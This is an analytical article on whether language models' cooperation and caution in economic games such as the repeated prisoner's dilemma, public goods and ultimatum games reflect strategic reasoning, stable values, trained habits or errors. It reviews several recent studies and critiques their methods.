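# Cooperation and caution in AI models: strategic thinking or trained habit?

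## What the question asks and what would answer it

Large language models are programs trained first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since about 2023, researchers have had them play the games that economists use to study people, in which each player's points depend on everyone's moves. The models often cooperate where a selfish player would not, turn down gambles with good average returns, or leave shared resources unspent. Researchers disagree about why. The models may be working out which moves earn more in the long run, acting on something like a value, following a habit from training that ignores the payoffs, or just missing the better move. The answer matters to anyone who lets a model negotiate or buy for them, because a habit and a strategy can produce the same moves in a test but different moves against a new opponent.

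*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how 25 models played 38 games. In several of these games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. In the best-known version, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. The players know that the game lasts ten rounds, so no reward or punishment can follow round ten, and defecting then earns more whatever the other player does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in about 57 per cent of final rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, hardly cooperated at all. People in comparable experiments cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds.

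Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as a "terminal value", pursuing it for its own sake, or may simply not apply the relevant strategic reasoning. The data are consistent with both explanations.

### How a model comes to play a game

The model plays the game entirely through text. The experimenter's software sends it a prompt containing the rules, a record of the rounds so far and a request to choose an option. The software then reads the choice from the model's reply, calculates the points, adds the result to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round. Affonso labels the options with random neutral letters, such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" cannot influence the answer. The opponent may be a different model, a copy of the same model (self-play) or a program that follows a fixed rule (a scripted opponent). Affonso ran the newest models only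 against scripted opponents, and only once for each combination of game and opponent, so their individual figures are imprecise.

Human subjects keep their winnings, but a model's points exist only as numbers in the next prompt. Whether a model tries to earn points depends on the prompt's instructions and on the model's training.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual course of that training. The developer first has the model predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments, and adjusts its internal numbers after each attempt to make the right continuation more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then rewarding answers preferred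 by human raters or by a second model that stands in for them. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the reward. Developers use such rewards to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Cooperative play could enter at any of these stages. The pretraining text describes people who share and keep promises, but it also includes textbooks that explain why a rational player defects. Raters who prefer considerate answers may strengthen the tendency to cooperate, even if they never see a game.

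### Why the last round is special

The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, one that earns its player less than another action whatever the others do.

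A player's best response is the move that earns them the most, given what the others do. When every player's move is a best response to the rest, the moves form a Nash equilibrium, so nobody can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of this game, although it gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

Backward induction extends the conclusion to ten rounds. In round ten both players defect because no round follows. Both know this in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate then to encourage cooperation later, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this argument requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, to be sure that the other is equally sure,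 and to stay sure even after watching the other cooperate round after round. A player who sees a slight chance that the opponent won't always defect can have good reason to cooperate for much of the game, so cooperation in round three is poor evidence of weak reasoning.

Defecting in round ten requires no such chain of assumptions. A player who wants points need only notice that the game is ending and that defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the opponent defects. Cooperation in the final round is therefore more informative than cooperation in any other round. But Claude Opus 4.6's final-round rate of 57 per cent needs careful interpretation, because it averages over opponents that the model treated very differently. Across its cooperation games, the model cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent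 of the time after the opponent had defected. A player with those two rates who ignored the ending would cooperate in about 57 per cent of final rounds if six in ten of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. The model may therefore have simply been copying the opponent's previous move in the final round, as in earlier rounds.

### When cooperation pays

Tit for tat, a famous strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game.

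Rules like these can make cooperation the selfish choice, provided that the players do not know which round is the last. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, and that the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in each round that takes place, which comes on average to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 5 now and at most 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

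3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Against a grim-trigger player, defecting gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later round, so it stops being profitable once the player can expect at least one later round on average. Above that threshold, two grim-trigger players who cooperate are in a Nash equilibrium. Tit for tat is a milder punishment, and an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, so the threshold against it rises to a continuation probability of 2/3.

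In strategic cooperation, a player cooperates because doing so brings a later benefit, and stops when it no longer does. Terminal cooperation continues even when no later reward or punishment can follow. In the middle of a long game the two look identical, and both look like habit, so a high cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether a player is thinking strategically or acting from habit.

The threshold suggests a better test. If the experimenter raises the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2, the condition becomes δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. With a 60 per cent chance of another round, a strategic player who faces grim trigger should cooperate in the original game and defect in the altered one, while a player who cooperates out of habit would have no reason to switch.

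People respond strongly to the chance of another round only after practice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools experiments with 2,415 subjects. As the chance of another round goes from 0.105 to 0.895, estimated first-round cooperation rises from about 20 to 81 per cent among subjects playing their fifteenth game, but only from about 49 to 62 per cent among those playing their first. A language model normally starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment on people who play and talk with an AI partner, cites evidence that GPT-4 does not respond to the chance of another round. That looks like a habit, but capable people also respond weakly when they are new to the game. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to let the model practise.

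### Four explanations and what each predicts

One possible explanation is that the situation triggers a default, meaning behaviour that stays nearly the same when the incentives change. The term describes only the behaviour, not its inner cause. On this account, the prompt resembles situations in which training favoured an accommodating answer, and the model gives that answer with the payoffs having little effect. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a paper on groups that must pay to avert a shared loss, is named after this kind of behaviour.

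A model that competently pursues a stable value could make the same moves. It would register that defection earns more but still cooperate, because it gives weight to fairness or to the other player's welfare. Cooperation could also be strategic, in which case it should look like Gemini 3 Pro's, which stopped suddenly in round ten.

The remaining possibility is that the model is trying to earn points but fails to find the better move. It may misread the payoffs or lose count of the rounds. It may also have the knowledge it needs but not use it, which van Duijn and colleagues call the knowing–doing gap. Their example is a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. People tend to take turns. GPT-4 could predict that pattern when asked, but kept choosing its own favourite every round. It coordinated better when the experimenters made it predict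 the other player's move before choosing. A fair test of ability therefore has to include some prompting like this.

The explanations come apart when an experimenter changes one feature of the game and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Triggered default | Stable value | Strategic cooperation | Failure to find the better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payoffs ten times larger | No change, unless big numbers act as a cue | No change if the value scales with the payoffs; less cooperation if it has a fixed price | No change | Perhaps fewer mistakes |
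| A different opponent | Same response, or the same simple rule | Changes only as the value implies | Cooperates where the opponent can reward or punish it; exploits those who never do | Goes on losing to an opponent it could beat |
| New wording, same payoffs | Possibly a large change | Little change | Little change | Better play when the wording makes the payoffs plain |
| An instruction to earn the most points | Little change | Plays the best-paying move if it accepts the goal; can name that move either way | Little change if it already plays for points | Tries, and still falls short |
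| A known last round | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Defects | Cooperates until someone points out the ending |

Telling a model which round is last tests whether its cooperation is strategic but reveals little else, so Affonso's endgame figures leave three possible explanations for the Claude models' behaviour. Instructing the models to maximise points would do more to distinguish between them. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

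Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change any best response, so a player who simply maximises average points should not react. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 and found more cooperation at the higher stakes. The paper attributes this to post-training and to human patterns of reasoning in the training text. Whatever the cause, the models were responding to something other than a change in the best response. Changing the payoffs relative to one another, as in the example with 2/3, does give a strategic player a reason to switch.

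A new opponent may play differently, and it can also change how the model expects its opponent to play. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models received a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the opponent was to them. Such signals could induce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This matters for every self-play result, because two copies of one model that read matching prompts will often choose alike. A player who expects its choice to be mirrored is in effect choosing between 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Philosophers dispute whether that is a good reason to cooperate, but a model that acts on it is doing more than following a habit. Scripted opponents, which range from plain tit for tat to extortion strategies designed to take the larger share, remove this complication.

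Rewording a question seems to be the cleanest test of a stable value, since a value should survive a paraphrase, but the answers the question allows matter too. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' answers about which of two values mattered more in the abstract with their choices in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract question also allowed the answers "equal" and "depends", the resulting ranking of values agreed much better with the forced choices in the dilemmas; for one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers as well, many models mostly declined to take a side and the agreement disappeared. A prisoner's dilemma requires one of two moves, so some of the preferences it appears to reveal may result from the forced choice.

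### Disposition, ability and training

Two terms help distinguish the explanations. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way by default, whatever the agent is able to do. Strategic capability is the ability to work out and carry out the action that best serves a given goal against given opponents. Game results mostly measure dispositions. For instance, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scores ten models on their play in five games and finds that two dimensions, competitiveness and trust in the opponent, capture 69 per cent of the differences between them. A model could score low on competitiveness because it cannot see how to compete, or because it can see how but does not compete.

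The words "for a given goal" matter because a payoff table does not fix what a player wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that payoffs need not represent self-interest. Suppose a player values each point the other player earns at 0.8 of its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 to it, while betraying a cooperator is worth only 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and defecting 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Cooperation is now the better move in both cases, in round ten as much as in round one, and the player chooses it by calculating correctly. Any weight above two thirds gives the same result. A player can therefore hold a value for its own sake and still be fully capable of strategic thinking, and an observer who scores it by its own points alone will mistake that value for incompetence.

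The arithmetic also narrows down what value Claude Opus 4.6 could have. A player that cared about the other's points to this degree would cooperate with defectors too, and the model almost never did. If a value lies behind its play, reciprocity is more likely than generosity. Affonso notes that fairness and mutual benefit appear in the Claude models' written reasoning even in the final round, which is consistent with reciprocity. But written reasons are weak evidence of what caused a choice. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct answer to every sample question came first. The models followed this pattern but gave other reasons for their answers.

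Knowing that all of this conduct comes from training doesn't settle the question, because a model's ability to prove theorems comes from training too. The answer depends on how much structure the training left in the model, which varies even between models trained in much the same way. The textbook gives two examples of this difference. Researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal record of the board. When they edited the record, the model's moves changed to suit the edited position. Another team trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly until the team introduced detours, when its performance collapsed, and the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible roads. The variety of the training examples seems to matter a lot. An Othello model trained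 on random games passed tests of coherence that a model trained on championship games failed. Training on cooperation could likewise leave a model with a working grasp of when and why to cooperate, or with a response that holds only in familiar situations.

### Caution

The same four explanations apply when a model avoids risk, but "risk-averse" has a more exact meaning than "cautious". Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with a higher average payoff. Economists measure it by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing, for an average of 50, and a person values money in proportion to its square root. The gamble's expected worth to them is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, and a sure 25 is worth the same, since √25 = 5. This person would give up half the average payoff to avoid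 the uncertainty, without making any error of reasoning.

Many games that researchers use to score risk-taking do not isolate this preference. In Affonso's results, 20 of the 25 models score below 0.09 on a risk-taking index that runs from 0 to 1, but the index is based partly on chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each may swerve or keep going. A player may swerve because it dislikes risk or because it expects the other to keep going, and in the second case swerving is the best response whatever the player's attitude to risk. Gambles with stated odds are a better test because they have no opponent. The person with square-root worth takes a sure 30 over the gamble and refuses a sure 20. A model that takes the sure amount at 30, at 20 and at 2 is either extremely risk-averse or ignoring the numbers, and an experimenter can find out which by raising the odds of winning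 until the gamble is nearly safe.

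## Comparing many models in the same games

Affonso's comparison of 25 models from seven developers suggests that models of equal strategic skill cooperate at different rates. If models cooperated only because they missed the better move, those rates should be about the same. The data cover 51,906 plays of 38 games and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games are social dilemmas or closely related games, and the rest test coordination, fairness, trust, bargaining, bidding, risk and what Affonso calls strategic depth.

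Affonso took the prompt layout and the neutral letters from Akata and colleagues' *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, which set the pattern for such experiments. The finding that GPT-4 failed to take turns over the concert also comes from that paper. Its models are now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Most studies of that period compared three to seven models in a handful of games, too few to tell one model's quirk from a trait shared across a developer's models.

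### Similar skill, different cooperation

The strategic-depth score is based partly on the beauty contest, a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and further steps of reasoning bring the guess down toward zero. The number of steps behind a guess g is log(g/50)/log(2/3), so 22 counts as about two steps. People's first guess is usually about 37.

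The models' depth scores range from 0.54 to 0.90, and their rates of successful coordination from 0.62 to 0.85. The standard deviations are small, at 11 per cent of the mean for depth and 6 per cent for coordination. Cooperation ranges from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso's headline figure of a 48-fold difference exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-5 Nano's rate is so close to zero. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 8.3 per cent, the ratio is below nine. The cooperation rate also mixes unlike games. One is the El Farol bar, where going out is worthwhile only if few others go, and neither choice is plainly cooperative. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperator earns 7 points, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Even so, the modest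 differences in skill are far too small to explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The models may still share a general skill and differ in whether they apply it to a social dilemma.

Cooperation also fell with each release of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), but rose with each release of Google's "Flash" models, from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (2.5) and 56.8 (3). These comparisons are among the most reliable in the paper because all six models faced the same pool of opponents, with five runs of each pairing in each game. The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7. Such reversals are hard to explain by growing ability and look more like side effects of training choices that change from one release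 to the next.

### The last round and the reply to a defection

Affonso uses the last two rounds to sort models into types. A "terminal cooperator" cooperates in more than half of its final rounds. A "strategic exploiter" cooperates more than half the time in round nine and less than 10 per cent of the time in round ten. An "unconditional defector" cooperates less than 20 per cent of the time throughout. A second test measures how often a model cooperates just after its opponent cooperates and just after it defects. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

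| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
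| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 played 72 of these games and cooperated in 40 of the ninth rounds and 41 of the tenth, so the announced ending had no visible effect on its cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, cut its cooperation by almost half and fits none of the three types. GPT-4.1 misses the "strategic exploiter" label only because its cooperation rate in round nine was 47 per cent. It is not a reasoning model, so a model can apparently respond to the last round without reasoning training.

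The Claude models may be less unusual than they look beside the human figure of 10 to 20 per cent. People in those experiments played other people, many of whom stopped cooperating before the end. The Claude models played scripted opponents, some of which cooperated to the end, so the models had far more cooperation to return.

Affonso's reading, that cooperation is a terminal value for these models, therefore goes beyond the evidence. Affonso acknowledges that the models may instead not apply backward induction to cooperation, and this remains possible because nobody asked them to compare the payoffs. Asking "which option earns you more in this round?" would show whether a model that cooperates at the end can identify the option that earns more. Changing the cover story, which Affonso also planned but did not do at scale, would have helped too.

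### Does the developer's name reveal a cause?

Affonso calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation and suggests post-training as the reason, in particular Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the feedback a model receives. This is hard to judge because the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, while the nine frontier models played only the scripted ones. The four Claude models in the frontier group were the most cooperative in the study. But in the larger group, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

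Opponents' behaviour could explain much of the gap in cooperation between Opus 4.6 and the standard Haiku. The reciprocity data show that, after the first round, Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku's. If Opus had faced Haiku's mix of opponents' moves and still cooperated at its own rates after cooperation and after defection, it would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of those rounds, against Haiku's 37 per cent. The gap would shrink from 31 points to 12. This correction probably goes too far, because a cooperative player also leads reciprocating opponents to cooperate more. But it leaves little support for the paper's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

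OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8, so the developer's name predicts little for those two companies. Affonso did not formally test the developer effect because there were too few models per company. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* found sharp differences within one family. In single rounds of chicken, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B kept going 96 per cent of the time, while the 3B and 30B versions always swerved. Models in the same family still behaved broadly alike across the paper's five games. The same paper estimates that comparisons between models become stable only after about 150 runs of a single-round game. By that standard, Affonso's single runs are too few to rank the frontier models in any particular game, although averages over many games are steadier. Affonso's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's overall rate is 64 to 79 per cent.

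Even if the models' behavior grouped perfectly by developer, that would not identify the cause, because companies differ in pretraining text, model sizes and every later stage of training. Separating the effect of post-training from the effects of pretraining and size requires comparing the same model before and after that stage.

### Tournaments with an uncertain end

A known last round tests only one kind of foresight. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead ended each match at random and told the players the odds. The standard tournament had two copies each of ten scripted strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone, and the program then replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers. The models were prompted to maximise their total score.

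The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns more points than defecting when each round has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of being the last, but not when the chance is 75 per cent. At those three levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85, 77 and 2 per cent of its moves, and GPT-4o Mini in 88, 87 and 96 per cent. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o Mini had no places left by the third phase, and Gemini held 17 of the 24 by the fourth.

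Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason strategically. They argue that memorised advice helps little against unfamiliar opponents in matches of random length, and they cite the explanations the models wrote with every move. In a 10 per cent sample, about 95 per cent of Gemini's explanations and 76 per cent of the OpenAI models' referred to how long the game might last.

Gemini's play rules out a fixed default, and it changed in the direction that strategic cooperation predicts. But a model that had learned to give the textbook answer, "defect", whenever a game looks like a single round would have produced the same numbers. The probability of the game ending jumped from 25 to 75 per cent, and testing values in between, such as 45 and 55 per cent, would be a harder test. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once.

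The written explanations add less evidence than one might expect from so many. When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 87 per cent of the moves where it mentioned the horizon and in 85 per cent of those where it did not. At 25 per cent, the figures were 63 and 82, a difference in the expected direction. At 75 per cent, only two sampled explanations left the horizon out, too few for a useful comparison. GPT-4o Mini once cited the 75 per cent chance of ending and then chose to cooperate to build trust.

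The short matches in that tournament can explain GPT-4o Mini's rise to 96 per cent. They lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves, and the model always opened by cooperating. It had few chances to retaliate. The same simple rule that gave 88 per cent in long matches would therefore give a higher figure in short ones.

### Asking for the strategy itself

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured each model's rule separately from the opponents it meets. They described a single previous round and asked for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The answers gave the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes, and the researchers could use these probabilities to calculate how the rule would fare against any opponent.

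Claude Sonnet 4 followed a rule called Forgiver, which defects only after the opponent has exploited it. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly repeated moves that had scored well and switched after moves that had not. GPT-5 followed a rule between Claude's and Gemini's, and Llama 3.3 70B played a lenient tit for tat.

Forgiver can be exploited when a game may end soon, which helps show whether Claude was responding to the incentives. An opponent who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in the second, when Forgiver defects in return. Forgiver then cooperates again and the cycle repeats. The opponent averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation would earn, so defecting gains nothing in an endless game. If the game may stop after any round, however, earning the 5 first is an advantage. With a 50 per cent chance of stopping after each round, constant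 defection earns 7.3 points on average and cooperation earns 6. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver at every stopping probability that Pal and colleagues tried, up to 50 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the game became more likely to stop, as a strategic player should, although their exact rules were not Nash equilibria.

In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected only in the last round. The other four models cooperated in every round of every game. Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models uses backward induction. But their standard prompt asked for one character and no explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning could not reason through the game before answering.

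Pal and colleagues also varied the stated goal. Their original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always. This is evidence against Claude Sonnet 4 firmly valuing cooperation for its own sake, though a model might do so and still put its user's goal first. A model that competently pursued points would not defect all the time, because against most reciprocating opponents in a long game, constant defection soon earns about 1 point a round, while cooperation would earn 3. The three models seem to have swapped one fixed rule for another in response to the added wording. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, which suits the goal better.

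A fixed rule can still perform well. Pal and colleagues held 15 tournaments among the five models' rules, and Claude's rule won 12.

The two studies disagree about Llama 3.3 70B. In this study, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after a defection, a pattern that matches no known strategy. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter standing for cooperation could also change from one round to the next. If so, a weak model that kept choosing the same letter would appear to switch between cooperating and defecting.

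### Offers that are too generous

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing. People offer a little over 40 per cent on average, partly because responders refuse offers they find insulting.

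Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 62.3 per cent for Mistral 7B and 67.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Fairness cannot explain offers above half, and fear of refusal is a poor explanation because nearly anyone would accept an even split. Yet the models' explanations often gave avoiding refusal as the reason for a generous offer.

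The answers depended heavily on whom the model was playing for. In a regression that controls for the size of the sum, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20 per cent when it advised a person on what to offer an AI. As a responder, it would accept about 10 per cent on average. It therefore offered far more than it would itself have demanded, but only in some roles. A stable value of generosity would not easily explain why it offered so much less when advising a person, so it seems more likely that the model was responding to the wording of the prompt.

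Ambiguous wording may also explain some of the large offers. The prompt gives the model "$10 to distribute", but the answer form uses "distribute" only for the other player's share. A model that entered the whole sum there and zero under "keep" would still pass the check that the two numbers add up. The wording cannot explain every large offer, since one Mistral response gave reasons for keeping $1 and giving away $9. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human preferences makes models too polite, but they did not compare models before and after such training. They also describe the models as leaving money on the table, although the prompts did not include an instruction to earn as much as possible.

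### When the scoring program makes the choice

All these results depend on software that turns text into moves. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reexamined the raw transcripts from their earlier study of 1,855 games among seven models and withdrew much of what they had claimed.

The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the fragments in which models read and write text. Some reasoning models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program filled in a move without reporting an error. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that move was "defect". Kimi K2, a Chinese reasoning model, returned an empty answer for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves and so was recorded as a habitual defector. With the empty answers included, cooperation among all the models seemed to fall to 76 per cent as the games went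 on, but among real answers it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent. In an auction game, the program filled in the theoretically ideal bid, so Kimi K2's empty answers looked like perfect play.

A second error concerned the standard for good play. In a bluffing game, each player drew a number from 1 to 6, claimed that number or a higher one, and could challenge the other's claim. A correct challenge earned 4 points and a false one lost 2. If a fraction p of claims are bluffs, challenging gains nothing on average when 4p − 2(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun later calculated, players bluff whenever they draw 1 or 2 and never otherwise. They therefore bluff on one third of all draws, but on two thirds of draws of 3 or below, which were the draws Pechon-Elkins and Chun had been measuring. Their first version had used a target of 0.340, derived from the wrong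 payoffs. When the recorded bluffing rate drifted to 0.344, they reported that the models were converging on the equilibrium. The filled-in moves, which were never bluffs, had lowered the rate. Among real answers, between 48 and 64 per cent were bluffs.

Mistakes of the first kind especially undermine claims about disposition. A move that the program fills in stays the same whatever the payoffs, the opponent or the wording, so in the data it looks exactly like a fixed default. It also distorts the results of models that are working properly, because they appear to be beating or losing to an opponent whose moves the program is supplying. The second kind can make a habit look like skilled play, or the reverse. An error in the analysis also led the first version to report, wrongly, that rephrasing the rules stopped two models from bluffing altogether. In the corrected data, rephrasing left Claude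 Haiku 4.5's bluffing rate at about 59 per cent and raised GPT-4o Mini's from 8 per cent to about 66.

Affonso's program discarded unreadable answers instead of replacing them, and the paper reports that fewer than 1 per cent were unreadable, so they probably do not explain GPT-5 Nano's defections. The equilibrium targets used for scoring are less reliable. In one of the strategic-depth games, each player asks for between $11 and $20. Under the printed rules, if the requests add up to more than $20, only the player who asked for less gets paid, and ties split the money. Two requests of at least $11 always exceed $20, so each player should undercut the other until both ask for $11. The paper gives the equilibrium as $15, but either player could then do better by asking for $14 and receiving all of it. If the program follows the printed rules, the scoring may penalise the better answer.

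GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, but the corrected transcripts show that it cooperated several times as often in the prisoner's dilemma that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used. In that game, 99 per cent of its answers were real, and the comparison would hold even if it had made every defection among all the models' real answers. The players could exchange promises before they moved, and the prompt did not tell them when the game would end.

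## What happens when models reason before they choose

To test whether cooperation comes from habit or strategy, researchers compare models that answer immediately with models that write out their reasoning first. Reasoning should weaken cooperation that is a quick habit, but preserve it or make it more selective if the model cooperates because it has weighed the situation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text, so it can do little to work out the payoffs before an immediate one-letter answer. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more computation, with each step building on the ones before.

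In experiments that David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in 2012, people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who reflected. The researchers called this pattern "spontaneous giving and calculated greed". One explanation is that cooperation usually pays in daily life, so people do it without thinking, and reflection lets them notice that an anonymous experiment is different. Li and Shirado (2025) note that later experiments on people gave mixed results. Their paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, applied the test to models.

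The test works only if reasoning doesn't change the player's goal. A player asked to analyse a game may decide that the point is to win, and may then defect whether or not their earlier cooperation was a habit.

### The public goods game

Li and Shirado began with the public goods game, a social dilemma for a group. Four players have 100 points each, and each player puts all of them into a common pot or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 400 to 800 and each player gets 200. If one player holds back, the pot grows from 300 to 600 and pays everyone 150, so the player who held back ends with 250. A contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor, so in a single round it costs 50 points whatever the others do. More generally, a player who starts with e and contributes c earns

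e − c + αC/N,

where C is the group's total contribution, α the multiplier and N the number of players. Contributing is a dominated action whenever α is smaller than N.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single games when it answered immediately. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell below 40 per cent, and with fifteen steps it was 33 per cent. Asking the model to review its first answer had a similar effect.

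But the prompt did not instruct GPT-4o to earn points. It contained the rules and a statement that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were uncertain. Li and Shirado describe one sample answer whose last step was about maximising self-interest, a goal that wasn't in the prompt. Reasoning may therefore have changed GPT-4o's goal as well as how well it pursued it.

### Five pairs of models

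Li and Shirado next compared five pairs of models, 100 times per game. The models played the public goods game, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and the dictator game, in which one player divides 100 points and the other has no say. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Pair | Points given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contribution in public goods game (%) |
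|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47, 30 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 49, 28 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41, 32 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50, 10 | 100, 0 | 64, 0 |

Every cooperation rate fell with reasoning, but the size of the drop differed between the two comparisons that tested the same model with and without it. Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating altogether in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed in either.

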